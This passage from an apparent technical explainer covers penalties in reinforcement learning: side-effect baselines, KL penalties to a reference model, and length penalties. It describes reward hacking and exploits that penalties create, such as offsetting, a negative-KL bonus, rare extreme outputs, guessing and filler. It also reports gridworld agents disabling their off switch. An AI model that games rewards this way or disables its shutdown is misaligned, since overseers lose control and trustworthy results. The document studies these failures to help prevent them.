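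The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never done anything. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to intervene. But this baseline causes a different fault in a second grid, where a belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent loses points at every later step. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

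*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. It compares the current state with the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing only on its most recent step. The agent is penalized once for removing the vase, when it earns the reward. After that, the baseline also contains an intact vase, so putting the vase back would not reduce the penalty.

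The table shows the results Krakovna and colleagues got by combining each baseline with the version of their preferred deviation measure that counts delays as well as permanent losses. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour, and 0 means interference or offsetting.

| Baseline | Sushi restaurant | Vase on a belt |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Usually leaves the dish alone (0.8) | Almost always saves the vase (0.98) |
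| Starting state | Takes the dish away (0) | Saves the vase |
| Inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Saves the vase, then puts it back (0) |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Saves the vase |

Interference and offsetting are both exploits created by the penalties. The agent earns the same 50 points of task reward whether or not it misbehaves, so only the penalty affects which it chooses. Weakening the penalty wouldn't help, because the task reward doesn't counteract it. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight strengths between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the one that performed best, but the bad combinations still scored 0. They chose the strength using a measure of true performance that the agent never saw. Developers rarely have such a measure, so the good results may be harder to reproduce in practice than the failures.

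### How to measure a change

The penalty also depends on how the designers measure deviation. They can measure only whether the agent could still return to the baseline state, but then any irreversible action receives the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without further penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues instead propose relative reachability, which is the average loss of access across all possible states. They illustrate it with a room containing two vases, which has four possible states. When both vases are intact, the agent can reach all four. If it breaks one vase, it loses access to two of the states, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. If it breaks both, it loses access to three, and the penalty rises to 0.75.

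A third grid contains a box that blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it aside, and the agent can later push it back, but the agent then ends up on the other side of the box. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact baseline, so the simpler measure gives both the maximum penalty. Under all three baselines, the agent took the short route, as it did with no penalty, so the simpler measure failed to prevent the side effect but didn't cause a new one. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer route under every baseline.

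The two design choices also interact. If the penalty counts only permanent losses, the agent incurs no penalty for taking the vase off the belt, because it can put the vase back. It then has nothing to offset, and even the ordinary inaction baseline works well. But that penalty ignores all reversible changes, including ones the designers might care about.

### Preserving the ability to do other things

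Turner and colleagues developed a broader measure, attainable utility preservation. They treat reward design as a repeated game in which the designers notice a mistake, correct the reward and let the agent continue. A correction comes too late if a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment. They therefore want the agent to preserve its ability to pursue the correct reward, even before anyone has specified it.

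The designers supply a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. For each auxiliary reward *i*, *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could earn from that reward after taking action *a* in state *s*. The penalty for an action is the sum of

|*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, nothing)|

over the whole set, where "nothing" means taking no action. The agent then divides this sum by its total ability to earn the auxiliary rewards if it does nothing, and multiplies the result by a strength λ. Random rewards work because many goals depend on the same things. A broken machine is an obstacle to almost anything someone might want to make with it. In the grid with the box, five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent the side effect.

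Relative reachability penalises only losses of ability, while Turner and colleagues also penalise gains. If an agent expects its operators to switch it off, escaping shutdown leaves it more able to earn every auxiliary reward than doing nothing would, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage escape. Krakovna and colleagues tested both versions with the inaction baseline, in a grid where the agent could disable its off switch. When the penalty covered only losses, the agent disabled the switch under both relative reachability and attainable utility. It left the switch alone when the penalty also covered gains. They warn, however, that penalising gains can also discourage improvements that people want.

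Comparing one step at a time can still miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact on the next step. By the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing on that step, so the stepwise baseline contains a broken vase too. The basic version of attainable utility preservation failed the off-switch test for a similar reason. Turner and colleagues explain this with a single auxiliary reward of 1 point for each step the agent stays on. At their default discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step, which is worth 249 points. The penalty for disabling the switch now is therefore 1 point instead of 250. The remedy is to simulate the future with and without the action, assuming in both cases that the agent does nothing afterwards.

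Too strong a penalty can keep the agent from finishing its task. In these grids, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, after which the agent can't earn any auxiliary reward. The scaled penalty for finishing is therefore λ, and the net reward is 1 − λ, or 0.33 at the default setting of 0.67. Whenever Turner and colleagues set λ above 1, the agent never finished the task by reaching the goal. They suggest starting with a strong penalty and lowering it until the agent does useful work, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough.

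Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the stepwise baseline is an incomplete solution. Calculating reachability between every pair of states is feasible only in very small environments. The baseline also assumes that doing nothing is safe. If the agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Comparing its actions with following the road would work better, but designers would then need to define inaction differently for each task.

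## Penalties for drifting from the original model

Developers of language models often add a penalty like those for side effects, but with the model from before reinforcement learning as the baseline. This KL penalty, which GRPO includes, penalizes the policy when its output probabilities differ from those of the reference model, a frozen copy of the earlier model.

### What the penalty charges for

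With this penalty, training maximises

E[*R*(*y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E[*R*(*y*)] is the average reward of the policy's outputs and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) over the policy's own outputs, where π(*y*) and π_ref(*y*) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to output *y*. It is zero if the two models agree on every output and positive otherwise.

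Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for its TRL training library explains that a policy trained only to maximize a reward model's score may fill its text with exclamation marks or emojis, or produce strings that aren't language at all. Such text is very improbable under the reference model, so the penalty discourages it.

In *Lecture 10*, Lambert derives the best policy under this objective. The policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(*R*/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose an exploit earns 1 point more than an honest answer, and the reference model produces it once in a million attempts. The best policy then uses the exploit about 2% of the time when β is 0.1 and 99.8% of the time when β is 0.05.

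The penalty therefore depends on how unusual a behaviour is, regardless of whether it is bad. If the reference model already cheats in 1% of its attempts, the best policy cheats 99.6% of the time even when β is 0.1. This matters in cases like *Countdown-Code*, where the model had already imitated some cheating before reinforcement learning.

### How the penalty can become a bonus

The exact KL divergence can't be negative, so an exact penalty never rewards the policy for drifting. But computing it would require summing over every possible text, so training software instead estimates it by adding up log(π/π_ref) for the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the policy has just sampled. This estimate is called K1.

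K1 can be negative for a single token. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.05 and the reference model gives it 0.20, the logarithm is ln(0.05/0.20), or −1.39. This does no harm when the policy samples from its full range of tokens, because tokens that are more likely under the policy than under the reference model have positive values, and they come up often enough to outweigh the negative ones.

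Many text generators don't sample from every possible token. Under top-k sampling, they choose only among the *k* most probable. Suppose the reference model gives four sensible tokens a probability of 0.20 each and spreads the remaining 0.20 over thousands of others. After drifting, the policy gives the four sensible tokens 0.05 each and the others 0.80 in total, with each of the others below 0.05. If *k* is 4, the generator still picks only the sensible tokens.

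| | Four sensible words | All other words | Average K1 | Effect on reward per token, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 for each word | −1.39 | +1.39 | | |
| How often they come up, full sampling | 20% | 80% | +0.83 | −0.08 |
| How often they come up, top-4 sampling | 100% | 0% | −1.39 | +0.14 |

The drift lowers the policy's reward by 0.08 points per token with full sampling but raises it by 0.14 points per token with top-4 sampling, or about 6.9 points for a 50-token answer. In many setups, that would be more than the policy could earn from the task.

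This is a created exploit. The generator picks each sensible word a quarter of the time, as it would with top-4 sampling from the reference model, so the text is no better or worse and earns the same original reward. Only the penalty term favours the drifted policy. Reading the rollouts wouldn't reveal the fault, but running the drifted policy with full sampling would, because it would then choose one of the unlikely words 80% of the time.

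A minimum answer length has a similar effect. The generator ignores the end-of-text token until the answer is long enough, so the policy can put most of its probability on that token without ending the text. Every ordinary word then has a lower probability than under the reference model and earns a bonus. Some copies of the FAQ wrongly describe the probability on the end-of-text token as low. The version that a user quotes in the forum thread *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation* correctly describes it as high. That version also warns about padding, the filler that software adds to make all answers in a batch the same length. If the software doesn't exclude padding from the estimate, the policy can gain reward by giving it very low probabilities.

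Hugging Face recommends sampling from the full distribution, with top-k sampling and the related top-p method turned off and no minimum length. According to its FAQ, these settings usually prevent the problem. The library's current index page, Hugging Face's *TRL*, still lists a training FAQ. TRL's trainer for PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, is now an experimental feature. Hugging Face's current *PPO Trainer* page lists no option for top-k sampling or a minimum length, and its debugging tips don't mention negative KL. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* still includes a recipe that samples from only the 100 most probable tokens, but it sets β to 0, so there is no penalty that could become a bonus.

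The FAQ explains what the faulty estimate rewards and warns that a model may learn this more easily than the task, but it gives no measurements. Reports from users are hard to interpret. In another forum thread, *Unstable PPO training*, a user posted a warning from TRL that the KL estimate had reached −5,529.82, possibly because of the generation settings. In one batch of the same run, the average ratio between new and old probabilities was above 10¹⁵, so something else had probably gone wrong too.

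### Estimators that train the wrong penalty

Even with full sampling, the penalty can go wrong through the way it enters training. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared K1 with a second common estimate, K3. If *r* is π_ref/π for a sampled token, then

K1 = −log *r*

K3 = *r* − 1 − log *r*

K1 and K3 both average to the exact KL divergence. In the example above, K3 is 1.61 for a sensible word and 0.64 for any other word. With full sampling, these average 0.83, the same as K1. K3 usually varies less from sample to sample, and it is never negative.

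Developers can subtract either estimate from the reward, or they can add it to the loss, the quantity that training reduces by adjusting the model's parameters. When the estimate is in the reward, it is a fixed number for each piece of text, and training makes text with lower estimates more likely. When it is in the loss, training adjusts the parameters to shrink the estimate for text already sampled, without accounting for how the adjustment changes which text the model produces next. The correct update is the sum of these two effects, but most software includes only one.

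K1's effect through the loss is zero on average, so putting K1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty. It pushes down the probability of each text the policy samples, and these pushes cancel because the policy samples texts in proportion to their probability. The correct update therefore comes entirely from the effect through the reward.

With β at 0.1, putting K3 in the reward subtracts 0.16 points for a sensible word and 0.06 for any other word. The sensible words score below average, so training makes them even rarer and the policy drifts further from the original model. K1 instead adds 0.14 for a sensible word and subtracts 0.14 for any other, which moves the policy back toward it.

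Using the k3 estimator in the loss, as GRPO does, penalizes the policy according to the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's choices instead of the policy's. This penalty grows when the policy stops using words that the reference model would use. It differs from the penalty in the objective, but still keeps the policy near the reference model.

| Estimate | Where it goes | What training actually penalises | Result |
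|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Drift, as intended | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Nothing on average | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Drift as intended, minus a forward KL term | Collapse |
| K3 | Loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable |

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with the penalty strength β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Putting K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse in both models at every strength. Putting K1 in the loss made Llama unstable at every strength except 0.1.

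K1 in the reward gave better models than K3 in the loss, the other stable version. At a β of 0.05, Qwen scored about 6% higher on mathematics tests and 19% higher on science tests, which were outside the training subject. Llama scored 16% and 4% higher. Weaker penalties generally gave better scores, and in a separate experiment on predicting the behaviour of code, training without any penalty worked best. The penalty was more useful when rollouts came from an older copy of the policy, as they often do in large training runs. In those cases, both stable versions steadied runs that were unstable without a penalty.

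The unstable and collapsing versions are implementation errors, not exploits like the top-k bonus. An exploit raises the total reward that the software calculates. When K3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference model, the average penalty rises and the policy loses reward. The scoring rule is sound, but the update is wrong. Putting the estimate in both the reward and the loss corrects the update for either K1 or K3, and both corrected versions outperformed K3 in the loss when Shah and colleagues tested them on Qwen.

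A developer trying to fix one of these faults could run into the other. Seeing negative KL, they might switch from K1 to K3, which would replace the bonus of 0.14 per token with a penalty of 0.16. TRL's PPO trainer subtracts the KL penalty from the reward and uses K1 by default, but it also offers K3. Training that subtracted K3 from the reward collapsed in Shah and colleagues' experiments, although they used a different training algorithm.

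### When a small KL still allows a huge reward

A penalty may fail to stop reward hacking even when its estimate and update are correct. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as the sum of an output's true value and an error. They ask how much reward a policy can gain from the error while its KL divergence from the original model stays small.

Whether a penalty for drifting from the reference model prevents reward hacking depends on how common extreme errors in the reward are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value *t* falls more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows. Kwa and colleagues proved that if rewards under the reference model are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any target *M* and any positive limit ε, some policy has an average reward above *M* and a KL divergence from the reference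 model below ε. If the heavy tail comes from the error and true value is light-tailed, such a policy is hardly more useful than the reference model when ε is close to zero. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The policy does this by behaving normally except for a rare output with an enormous reward error in its favour. If it produces such outputs a fraction α of the time, and the reference model does so with a much smaller probability *q*, the KL divergence is roughly α log(α/*q*). If the errors are heavy-tailed, *q* isn't small enough to make the logarithm large, so a small α keeps the divergence small.

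In the table, the heavy-tailed rewards exceed *t* with probability 1/*t*² and the light-tailed rewards with probability e^(−*t*). The policy exceeds *t* a fraction 10/*t* of the time, so these outputs contribute at least 10 points to its average reward in every row. (The distributions are invented for the example.)

| Reward to exceed | How often the policy exceeds it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
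|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can make the penalty arbitrarily small by producing rarer and more extreme outputs. In the last row, 99,999 answers in 100,000 are as good as before, and the remaining one accounts for nearly all the reward. With the light tail, the same gain always involves a KL divergence of about 10.

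By the sorting test, this mitigation merely fails. The original reward already favoured the extreme outputs, and the KL penalty on them is too small to matter. Increasing β wouldn't help in principle, because the policy could always move further down the table.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of random token sequences and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, but the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

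They then searched for token sequences that the larger reward model would score unusually highly. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would give a policy a KL divergence of 13.35, which is very large for a gain of less than 0.03 points of average reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, though, and other reward models might behave differently.

The penalty can also fail when errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty lets true value grow without limit if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper bound. But they think the two are not independent in practice. Earlier work found that training against small reward models eventually lowers true performance, and they attribute this to high-error outputs also tending to be bad.

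Bounding the reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, so a pass-or-fail check is safe from it. But a bound can create a new problem. If developers train a trading program on profit and cap each gain and loss, training penalizes a ruinous loss no more than a large one.

### A penalty on the states a policy reaches

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose two changes to the penalty. They consider a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as ordinary human drivers. Average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes among human drivers because they almost never stop indefinitely on a motorway ramp. The correlation breaks down once self-driving cars learn to block the ramp, as in the traffic task described earlier.

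The first change is to compare the states that the trained and base policies reach, as well as the actions they take. A penalty on actions alone would be small for a policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, even though the patient's blood glucose can end up far outside the healthy range.

The other change is to replace KL, which averages log(π/π_base), with the chi-squared divergence, which averages π/π_base − 1. If a policy makes an outcome 10,000 times more likely, that outcome counts for about 9 in the KL average and 9,999 in the chi-squared average. In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence stays at about 100 in every row, so rarer and more extreme outputs no longer avoid the penalty.

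Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of its rewards. ρ is the correlation between proxy and true reward under that policy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so training may have made the policy worse.

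The bound holds only if rewards have a finite standard deviation. If the probability of a reward exceeding *t* in the earlier example were 1/*t*^1.5, the chi-squared divergence would fall from about 3 at a reward of 1,000 to 0.1 at 1,000,000, and the loophole would reopen.

They tested the penalty in the four kinds of simulator that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used, and in a chatbot task. The table gives the median true reward from five runs (higher is better).

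| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the base policy. The ordinary KL penalty prevented or nearly prevented this, but it produced almost no improvement in the pandemic and insulin tasks. Policies trained with the chi-squared penalty outperformed the base policy in all five tasks.

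The evidence is weakest for chatbots. When a chatbot writes a single answer, penalizing states is equivalent to penalizing actions, so the only change left to test is the switch from KL to chi-squared. That switch raised the score by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of the KL scores across runs, which was 0.27. The "true" reward in this test was a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction between states and actions to matter more for models that use tools or hold long conversations.

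The table also shows each method at its best penalty strength, selected using the true reward. The theorem gives a recommended strength, but calculating it requires ρ, which developers can't measure without the true reward either. Finally, nobody can compute the divergence between visited states directly, so a second network estimates it by learning to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. The resulting penalty is always positive, so it can't turn into a bonus, but it could shrink to almost nothing if the policy found bad states that the network mistook for normal ones.

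### Whether developers still use the penalty

In early work on RLHF, developers chose a target for the KL divergence, and the software adjusted β during training, raising it when the policy drifted too far and lowering it when the policy stayed too close. Lambert reports that developers later moved to a small fixed β or none. For example, the open-instruct library uses 0.05, and Hugging Face's recipes set β to 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1 and to 0 for several more recent variants of GRPO.

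Developers of models that use tools have gone further in this direction. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up learning, and the recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. When Lambert and his colleagues tested a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, it made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to 0. Developers of such agents now worry more about drift between the policy they are updating and the slightly different copy that generated the rollouts. They control it by ignoring tokens on which the two differ too much.

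Lambert's explanation is that mechanical checks are much harder to over-optimise than reward models. Some still support the penalty as a safeguard, and Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 402* lists reward hacking among the risks of training without it. But at the strengths now in use, the penalty provides very little protection against hacking a pass-or-fail check. If the reference model produces an exploit once in a million attempts, a policy that always used it would lose β × ln(1,000,000), or 13.8β. At a β of 0.001, that is about 0.014 points, against a reward of 1 for passing. KL penalties also did little to reduce the share of loopholes that the policy found in SocioHack. Removing such a weak penalty eliminates any exploit it might create and gives up almost no deterrence.

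## Length penalties and length bonuses

Reinforcement learning often makes a language model's answers longer without making them much better. Every extra token takes computing time, so developers add a length penalty, which lowers the reward as an answer grows. But the penalty can make a quick guess score higher than careful reasoning, and a bonus for length can reward filler.

### Why answers grow longer

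When people compare two answers, the longer one often has more detail and wins. A reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward length itself, and the policy then gets a higher reward for writing longer answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on chat requests with GRPO and a reward model. Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a test in which a language model judges pairs of answers, rose from 77.2 to 90.6, and its average answer grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343.

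The smaller Qwen3-4B improved on the same test, from 66.6 to 85.8, while its answers also doubled in length. Its score on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, fell from 40.1 to 33.9. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the judge's bias toward long answers.

An early remedy was to remove the reward model's preference for length. *ODIN* (2024) trained a reward model with separate outputs for length and content, then discarded the length output before reinforcement learning. This doesn't help with mechanical checks, which have no such preference to remove.

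Models trained on mechanical checks can still become wordy. If a correct answer earns 1 point at any length, extra reasoning increases the expected reward even when it barely raises the chance of success. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics with ordinary GRPO, its answers on MATH500 grew from 3,994 tokens to 5,006, while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. Its answers to the harder AIME 2024 problems got shorter, so this training doesn't always lengthen answers.

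GRPO's original formula is another cause, because it divides each rollout's update by the rollout's length. A wrong answer with an adjustment of −1 gets −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, credits the work on a variant called Dr. GRPO with finding and removing this bias.

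Some of the extra reasoning is redundant. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, cut a model's reasoning short on MATH500 and made it answer at once. The model still solved over 90% of the problems it had solved with its full reasoning when it kept the first 75% of that reasoning, about three-quarters when it kept the first half, and nearly half when it kept the first quarter.

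### When guessing pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and every token costs γ points. An answer of *n* tokens that is right with probability *p* then earns *p* − γ*n* on average. Reasoning scores higher than guessing only if the gain in accuracy exceeds γ times the number of extra tokens, so the break-even charge is

γ = (*p*(reasoning) − *p*(guess)) / (*n*(reasoning) − *n*(guess))

For example, suppose a guess takes 50 tokens and is right 30% of the time, while reasoning takes 2,050 tokens and is right 80% of the time. Guessing and reasoning earn the same expected reward when the length penalty is 0.50/2,000, or 0.00025 points per token.

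| Charge per token | Average reward for guessing | Average reward for reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.0001 | 0.295 | 0.595 |
| 0.00025 | 0.2875 | 0.2875 |
| 0.0005 | 0.275 | −0.225 |

A length penalty above the break-even level turns guessing into a new exploit. Under the original reward, reasoning scores 0.80 and guessing scores 0.30, so guessing scores higher only because of the penalty.

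The break-even charge varies from problem to problem. On a harder problem, a guess might be right 5% of the time and an answer reached after 8,050 tokens of reasoning 45% of the time, which gives a break-even charge of 0.00005 per token. A charge of 0.0001 would then preserve reasoning on the first problem but eliminate it on the harder one. The break-even charge is also lower for a weak model that gains little from reasoning.

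### Models that stop reasoning

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, trained Llama3.1-8B on mathematics with a cosine length reward, which varies smoothly with length and depends on whether the answer is correct. The model's answers shrank to an average of 9 tokens, and its average accuracy on five tests was 9.5%. After training without a length reward, the averages were 697 tokens and 15.9%.

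The 688 tokens of reasoning raised this model's accuracy by only 6.4 percentage points. By the break-even rule, a penalty of about 0.00009 per token would be enough for the nine-token answers to earn more reward. This is a rough estimate, since the cosine reward doesn't subtract a fixed amount per token. On a multiple-choice science test with four options, the shortened model scored 25.8%, about the same as random guessing.

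Wang and colleagues call this length collapse. Qwen2.5-7B showed a milder form, in which its responses got much shorter during training while the reward kept rising. When asked to solve a simple inequality, the model gave the correct interval without any working. A mechanical check can't distinguish this answer from a reasoned one, but average accuracy on the five tests was 33.7% with the length reward and 39.3% without it.

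They also report training collapse, in which reward and length fall together, under a different penalty that adapts to each problem's difficulty. Because the policy loses reward, this is a training failure, not an exploit.

A length penalty can seem to work early in training but reduce quality later. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (RecGPT-Mobile Team, 2026) describes a model that predicts a shopper's next search from recent clicks and purchases. The team subtracted a length penalty from the reward for every output, good or bad. Early in training, the median reasoning length fell to 6 tokens and the quality score reached 72.8%, close to the 73.2% the team eventually got without a penalty. With more training, the share of outputs containing visible reasoning fell from 72% to 0.2%, and quality fell to 64.8%.

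The final outputs still read well: the judging model scored them 0.806 for expression, compared with 0.764 for the model trained without a penalty. But the score for whether the shopper's behaviour supported the prediction fell from 0.762 to 0.388. A developer who checked only whether the outputs looked like plausible searches would have thought the model had improved.

At one stage the model wrote a single token of "reasoning" before its prediction. The team tested whether this token was a compressed summary. Deleting it lowered quality by 11 points, but swapping it for a shuffled token made almost no difference. The token apparently just marked where the prediction should begin.

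### Counting brevity only in correct answers

The most common fix is to reward brevity only when the answer is correct. Han and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They generated three full answers and nine truncated ones for each problem, then gave the shortest answer the largest length reward. The table shows average results on five mathematics tests.

| Who gets the length reward | Accuracy | Tokens |
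|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 58.9% | 4,765 |
| No answers | 62.4% | 3,974 |
| Correct answers only | 63.3% | 2,710 |
| All answers | 60.2% | 4,658 |

Rewarding brevity in wrong answers as well as correct ones worked worse than having no length reward, possibly because a short wrong answer could outscore a long correct one. If the same formula covered every answer, the shortest wrong answer would earn 0.1 for format and 1.19 for length, a total of 1.29. The longest correct answer would earn 0.1 for format, 0.9 for accuracy and 0.05 for length, a total of 1.05.

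The model's answers stayed long, even though these scores would seem to favor short guesses. Han and colleagues argue that wrong answers blurred the signal to shorten correct ones. The result may also reflect how sensitive the setup was. Raising the weight on length from 1 to 1.5, with a slightly higher weight on accuracy, also produced long answers, averaging 4,482 tokens. The experiment is good evidence against rewarding short wrong answers, but it doesn't establish why the answers stayed long.

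The RecGPT-Mobile team's first repair was similar. It applied the penalty only to outputs that passed a quality threshold, and only for reasoning beyond a fixed budget. Quality recovered to 74.0%, and visible reasoning returned in 97.4% of outputs, with a median length of 42 tokens.

But this repair doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If the length penalty applies only to correct answers, the average reward is *p*(1 − γ*n*). In the earlier example, that is 0.30 − 15γ for guessing and 0.80 − 1,640γ for reasoning, so guessing has the higher average reward once γ exceeds about 0.00031, compared with the old threshold of 0.00025. Lucky guesses still earn nearly the full reward, and long correct answers are still penalized for every token.

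A length penalty can make a correct answer score below a wrong one. A wrong answer earns 0, while a correct answer earns 1 minus γ for each token, so any correct answer longer than 1/γ tokens has a negative score. At γ = 0.0001, the threshold is 10,000 tokens.

### Adjusting for difficulty

In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied a fixed penalty per token on correct answers. They expected it to be too harsh on hard problems, which need long reasoning, and too lenient on easy ones.

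They also point out that wrong answers distort the comparison within a group. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct, with 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, and the penalty is 0.0001 per token. Their rewards are 0.9 and 0.7, and the wrong answers get 0, so the group average is 0.2 and the correct answers' advantages are 0.7 and 0.5. If the algorithm compared the correct answers' lengths only with each other, the advantages would be 0.85 and 0.65. Because the wrong answers have no length penalty, they weaken the reinforcement of both correct answers, but they don't change which one scores higher.

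Peng and colleagues changed the length term to compare lengths only among correct answers, and multiplied it by the share of rollouts that were correct. If one rollout in eight is correct, the penalty has an eighth of its full strength. The table shows accuracy and average tokens for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model already trained with reinforcement learning, on tests ordered from easiest to hardest.

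| Test | No length penalty | Fixed charge | Adjusted charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.2%, 1,424 | 77.2%, 224 | 86.9%, 672 |
| MATH500 | 89.5%, 2,843 | 89.1%, 2,036 | 88.8%, 2,082 |
| AMC 2023 | 82.3%, 4,468 | 79.4%, 3,226 | 83.2%, 3,515 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.8%, 7,994 | 27.5%, 6,437 | 29.8%, 6,109 |

The fixed penalty lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by 3.3 points, which is only about one problem in 30. The largest loss was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, where accuracy dropped by 10 points and the model used 84% fewer tokens. The penalty was therefore harsh even on easy problems. Training used only past competition problems, so the shorter answers probably generalized to types of questions that weren't in the training data. The adjusted penalty avoided nearly all of the loss on GSM8K.

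Other adjustments can penalize length too heavily on easy problems. One method, called Efficiently, takes the difference between an answer's length and the group average, then divides it by the spread of lengths in the group. On an easy problem, all the answers might be within a few tokens of each other, so ten extra tokens can count as an extreme deviation. On a hard problem with a spread of 3,000 tokens, an answer may need thousands of extra tokens to receive the same penalty.

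Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with this method at two strengths. Accuracy on MATH500 was 76.0% at one strength and 60.5% at the other, compared with 87.2% under ordinary GRPO. On the much harder AIME 2024, accuracy was about the same as under GRPO, and the answers were still around 10,000 tokens long. When asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, the model wrote one line of faulty working and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i. Peng and colleagues' method also divides by the spread of lengths, but it didn't cause a similar loss of accuracy in their tests.

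RecGPT-Mobile adjusts for difficulty by giving each input its own length budget, based on the shorter acceptable outputs in its group. Inputs with fewer than two acceptable outputs get no length pressure. This method cut the median reasoning length from 42 tokens to 24 and raised quality from 74.0% to 75.2%. However, the budget shrinks as the model's outputs get shorter, until it reaches a fixed minimum, so that minimum has to be long enough for the inputs that need reasoning.

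A more basic difficulty is that the success rate measures how often the model passes, not how much reasoning it needs. A problem that the model always solves with 3,000 tokens of careful work looks easy and gets the full length penalty, as does a problem on which the model has found a way to cheat.

### Paying for length

Some rewards set an exact target length and subtract a penalty proportional to |*n* − *T*|, where *n* is the number of tokens generated and *T* is the target. If the target is 1,000 and the model finishes its reasoning in 600, it can remove the whole penalty by adding 400 tokens of filler. RecGPT-Mobile rejects exact targets for this reason and penalizes only tokens above the budget. The paper doesn't test this argument with an experiment, but the incentive follows from the formula. The filler would be a created exploit, since it does nothing for the original reward.

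One length correction can lead to another, as *Gazal-R1* (Adly, Samy and Fawzy, 2025) shows. The researchers trained a medical model of the same name to reason through multiple-choice questions, and at first penalised answers that came too close to the maximum length. The average answer fell from 1,428 tokens to 245, then rose to 465. Some of the shorter answers were poorly written or seemed to contain invented claims, and the penalty began to suppress reasoning that the questions required.

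They replaced it with a cosine length reward, which scored correct answers higher for being short and wrong answers higher for being long. Rewarding long wrong answers was meant to encourage the model to think harder about questions it got wrong. Answers gradually grew longer, but the model also began to repeat phrases to raise its score. The fix created this exploit too, because only the length term rewards the repetition. The accuracy reward gives a wrong answer 0 points whether or not it repeats itself.

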